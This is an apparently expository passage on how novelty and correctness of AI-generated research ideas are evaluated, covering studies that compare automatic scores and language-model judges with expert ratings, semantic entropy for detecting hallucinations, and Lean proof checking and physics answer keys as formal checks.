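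Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, makes a similar argument about hallucinations, false statements that language models make up. An output that departs from the training data could be a hallucination or a fact that the data left out, and nothing available during training shows which it is. A second model trained to detect hallucinations has the same problem with statements unlike its training examples.

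### Tests against experts' ratings

Even if a novelty score can't identify true ideas, it might match experts' judgments of which ideas are new. Bao and colleagues tested this by using 26 language models to generate hypotheses from the problems described in recent preprints, then asking the preprints' authors to rate them. In all, 5,259 scientists provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

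A test of the automatic methods used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each pair rated by one scientist. It measured how often a method picked the hypothesis the scientist found more novel. Semantic distance, unusual word combinations and perplexity all did about as well as guessing.

Models acting as judges did no better when they rated each hypothesis separately. They agreed with the scientist on only 30% to 43% of pairs, partly because they often gave both hypotheses nearly the same rating. When Bao and colleagues asked them to compare the two directly, agreement rose to between 53% and 61%. However, the models' preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its logic.

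Learning from people's ratings helped, as it did in the telescope surveys. Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings, and it agreed with the scientists on about 63% of pairs. A version trained only on biology agreed with them on 69% of pairs in that field. Independent conference reviewers agree about 61% of the time on which of two papers is better, though judging papers is a different task.

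Another version learned only from novelty ratings. The table shows how well it predicted the scientists' ratings of novelty and of truth.

| Field | Picked the hypothesis rated more novel | Picked the hypothesis rated more likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64% | 49% |
| Chemistry | 66% | 53% |
| Medicine | 62% | 44% |
| Social science | 63% | 50% |

The model had learned something about what experts find novel, but this barely helped it predict what they believe. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the experts' judgments about whether they are true are still opinions.

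Distance from a scientist's own hypothesis did correlate with that scientist's beliefs. Scientists thought hypotheses closer to their own were more probable and feasible, but less novel. This may partly reflect a preference for familiar ideas, and an automatic scorer would seldom have data on what a particular scientist already believes.

The judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the scientists' ratings.

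Models rarely hypothesized that an expected effect was absent. The human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors did, none of the models did.

Language models also tended to avoid negative answers in *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026). Schopf and Färber collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a five-point scale. They tested seven language models on 277 of the ideas, providing about 25 related papers per idea on average. No model correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had rated "not novel".

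GPT-5 did best overall, but its ratings differed from the reviewers' by an average of 0.93 points. Giving every idea a 3 would have produced a smaller average error, 0.86 points. GPT-5's explanations still included 86% to 90% of the reviewers' arguments, so a plausible explanation was weak evidence that the rating was right.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), the best of three embedding measures correlated with experts' novelty scores at 0.33, explaining about 11% of the variance. GPT-5.2 did considerably better. However, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews of papers gave too much space to technical validity and too little to novelty. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be better judges.

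### What changed when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts' ratings also have weaknesses. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to each write an idea for a new way of prompting language models. A program using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

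The AI ideas received an average novelty rating of 5.64 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's ratings to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed with this sorting only 56.1% of the time, and the best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

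In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the papers, also without knowing the ideas' origins.

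| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and their early advantage disappeared. Their final averages were lower, but with so few ideas this could be chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse in the end.

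Effectiveness fell because some reviewers had assumed, before the experiments, that a method would work, whereas nearly all of them looked at the results afterwards. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

The fall in novelty is more surprising, because the researchers weren't allowed to change the central idea. Similar work published in the meantime probably doesn't explain it, since the human ideas faced the same delay and kept their novelty ratings. The researchers dropped a planned study with human participants from six AI ideas because it would have cost too much, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusion. Another AI idea required a dataset that does not exist.

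An idea's first novelty rating was almost uncorrelated with its later one (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ideas). With only 24 AI ideas, their true correlation could still be nearly 0.4, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker. The result is also limited to ideas about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model.

Carrying out research ideas takes substantial resources, so *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared AI-generated ideas with later papers instead. A language model generated 100 ideas using papers published before June 2023 and 100 without them. Jiang looked for close matches among 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. Each idea received the score of its most successful match, based on citations and publication at a leading conference, or zero if it had no match.

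Ideas generated with the help of earlier papers averaged 0.30, compared with 0.12 for the others. An AI judge rated the two groups almost equally on overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Within the first group, ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.29.

This doesn't prove that the judge was wrong about novelty. Jiang's score doesn't compare ideas with earlier papers, so an unoriginal idea can score well if the field keeps working on the same subject. The score also gives a new idea zero if nobody takes it up in time. The model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included papers from the first six months of the test period.

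### Asking the same question several times

When a question has a definite answer, a developer can look at whether a model answers it consistently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

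$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c).$$

Suppose somebody asks a model ten times where an event took place. If it names Paris every time in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy is zero, although the entropy of the exact wordings is 2.3 nats. If it names Paris five times, Lyon three times and Marseille twice, the semantic entropy is 1.03 nats, which is a reason to distrust any one answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of language models and question sets. Its average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning.

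The method targets errors that change from one attempt to the next. If many websites in the training data repeat the same wrong birth date for a composer, a model may give that date all ten times. The semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model gave the correct date every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address errors a model has learned consistently.

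Semantic entropy can also flag good answers. If somebody asks for a composer born in the eighteenth century, Haydn, Mozart and Beethoven are all correct, but they have different meanings and raise the entropy. A request for ten research ideas is an extreme case, because the user wants the answers to differ. Ten unrelated ideas would have a semantic entropy of 2.3 nats whether they were all promising or all useless.

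An idea isn't better because a model generates it repeatedly. The program that Si and colleagues used in 2024 generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Asking other models may not provide an independent check either. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem, were unusually similar to one another. Several such models may therefore agree because they share a mistake.

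### Proof checkers and answer keys

Mathematics has a check that does not depend on familiarity or agreement. Lean is a computer language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules.

AI agents have solved famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026 and, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), fully formulated its results in Lean. Lean's proof-checking kernel would apply the same rules to a familiar argument and to one unlike anything in the literature, without measuring how much either resembles earlier proofs.

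Some mathematicians already wait for this check before they publish. Computational Complexity also reports that Tristan Buckmaster released Lean-verified proofs of three results on fluid flow and related problems, but held back another result because its verification hadn't finished.

A proof checker such as Lean gives a direction only when someone has a proof to check. If Lean accepts a proof of a conjecture, the conjecture is true, and if it accepts a proof of the negation, the conjecture is false. But if it rejects an attempted proof, the conjecture could still be true or false. People also have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intended. If they leave out a condition, Lean may certify a proof of a different theorem.

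Physicists can check a calculation against a known answer, but a mismatch doesn't always mean the calculation is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by experts. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

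Two of the problems didn't fully specify their conventions. Chandra and colleagues discovered this only after the final runs, and their answer key accepts every convention the models used. An answer key could also be wrong, as the ozone instrument at the South Pole was. When two answers differ, someone has to go through the calculation to find out why.

### Correct results that don't matter

Lean can certify that a result is correct, but not that it is important. It can certify that 123 × 457 = 56,211 just as it can certify a famous theorem. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, AI contributors write and review formal mathematics and Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but people decide which areas to develop.

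Chandra and colleagues make a similar distinction in physics. Before a researcher has a calculation with a checkable answer, somebody has to build a theory, choose a question and turn that question into a calculation. They suggest this may be why AI agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, even though the best ones could solve nearly all the problems in the test.

In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion discusses Emanuele Ratti's scale for ranking the importance of results from machine learning in biology. Results at the lowest level add one more model to a familiar family. Higher-level results force researchers to revise the family, and those at the top change the concepts researchers use to describe the subject. Ratti argues that machine learning in biology reaches only the lowest level. Champion disagrees, arguing that a system can start from existing concepts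 and still lead researchers to change them. A new text's semantic distance doesn't show where its result belongs on this scale, because an odd text may not change anyone's beliefs.

For most research, a person or a model has to judge importance without a formal check. The AI judges that Bao and colleagues tested rated almost every hypothesis as fairly good, while scientists rated weak ones harshly, so the AI judges would have trouble picking out the few ideas that matter. Encouraging the AI judges to give extreme ratings increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale. Scientists used more of the scale but leaned toward safe choices. An extra point for probability raised their willingness to pursue a hypothesis by 0.31 points, while an extra point for novelty raised it by only 0.12.
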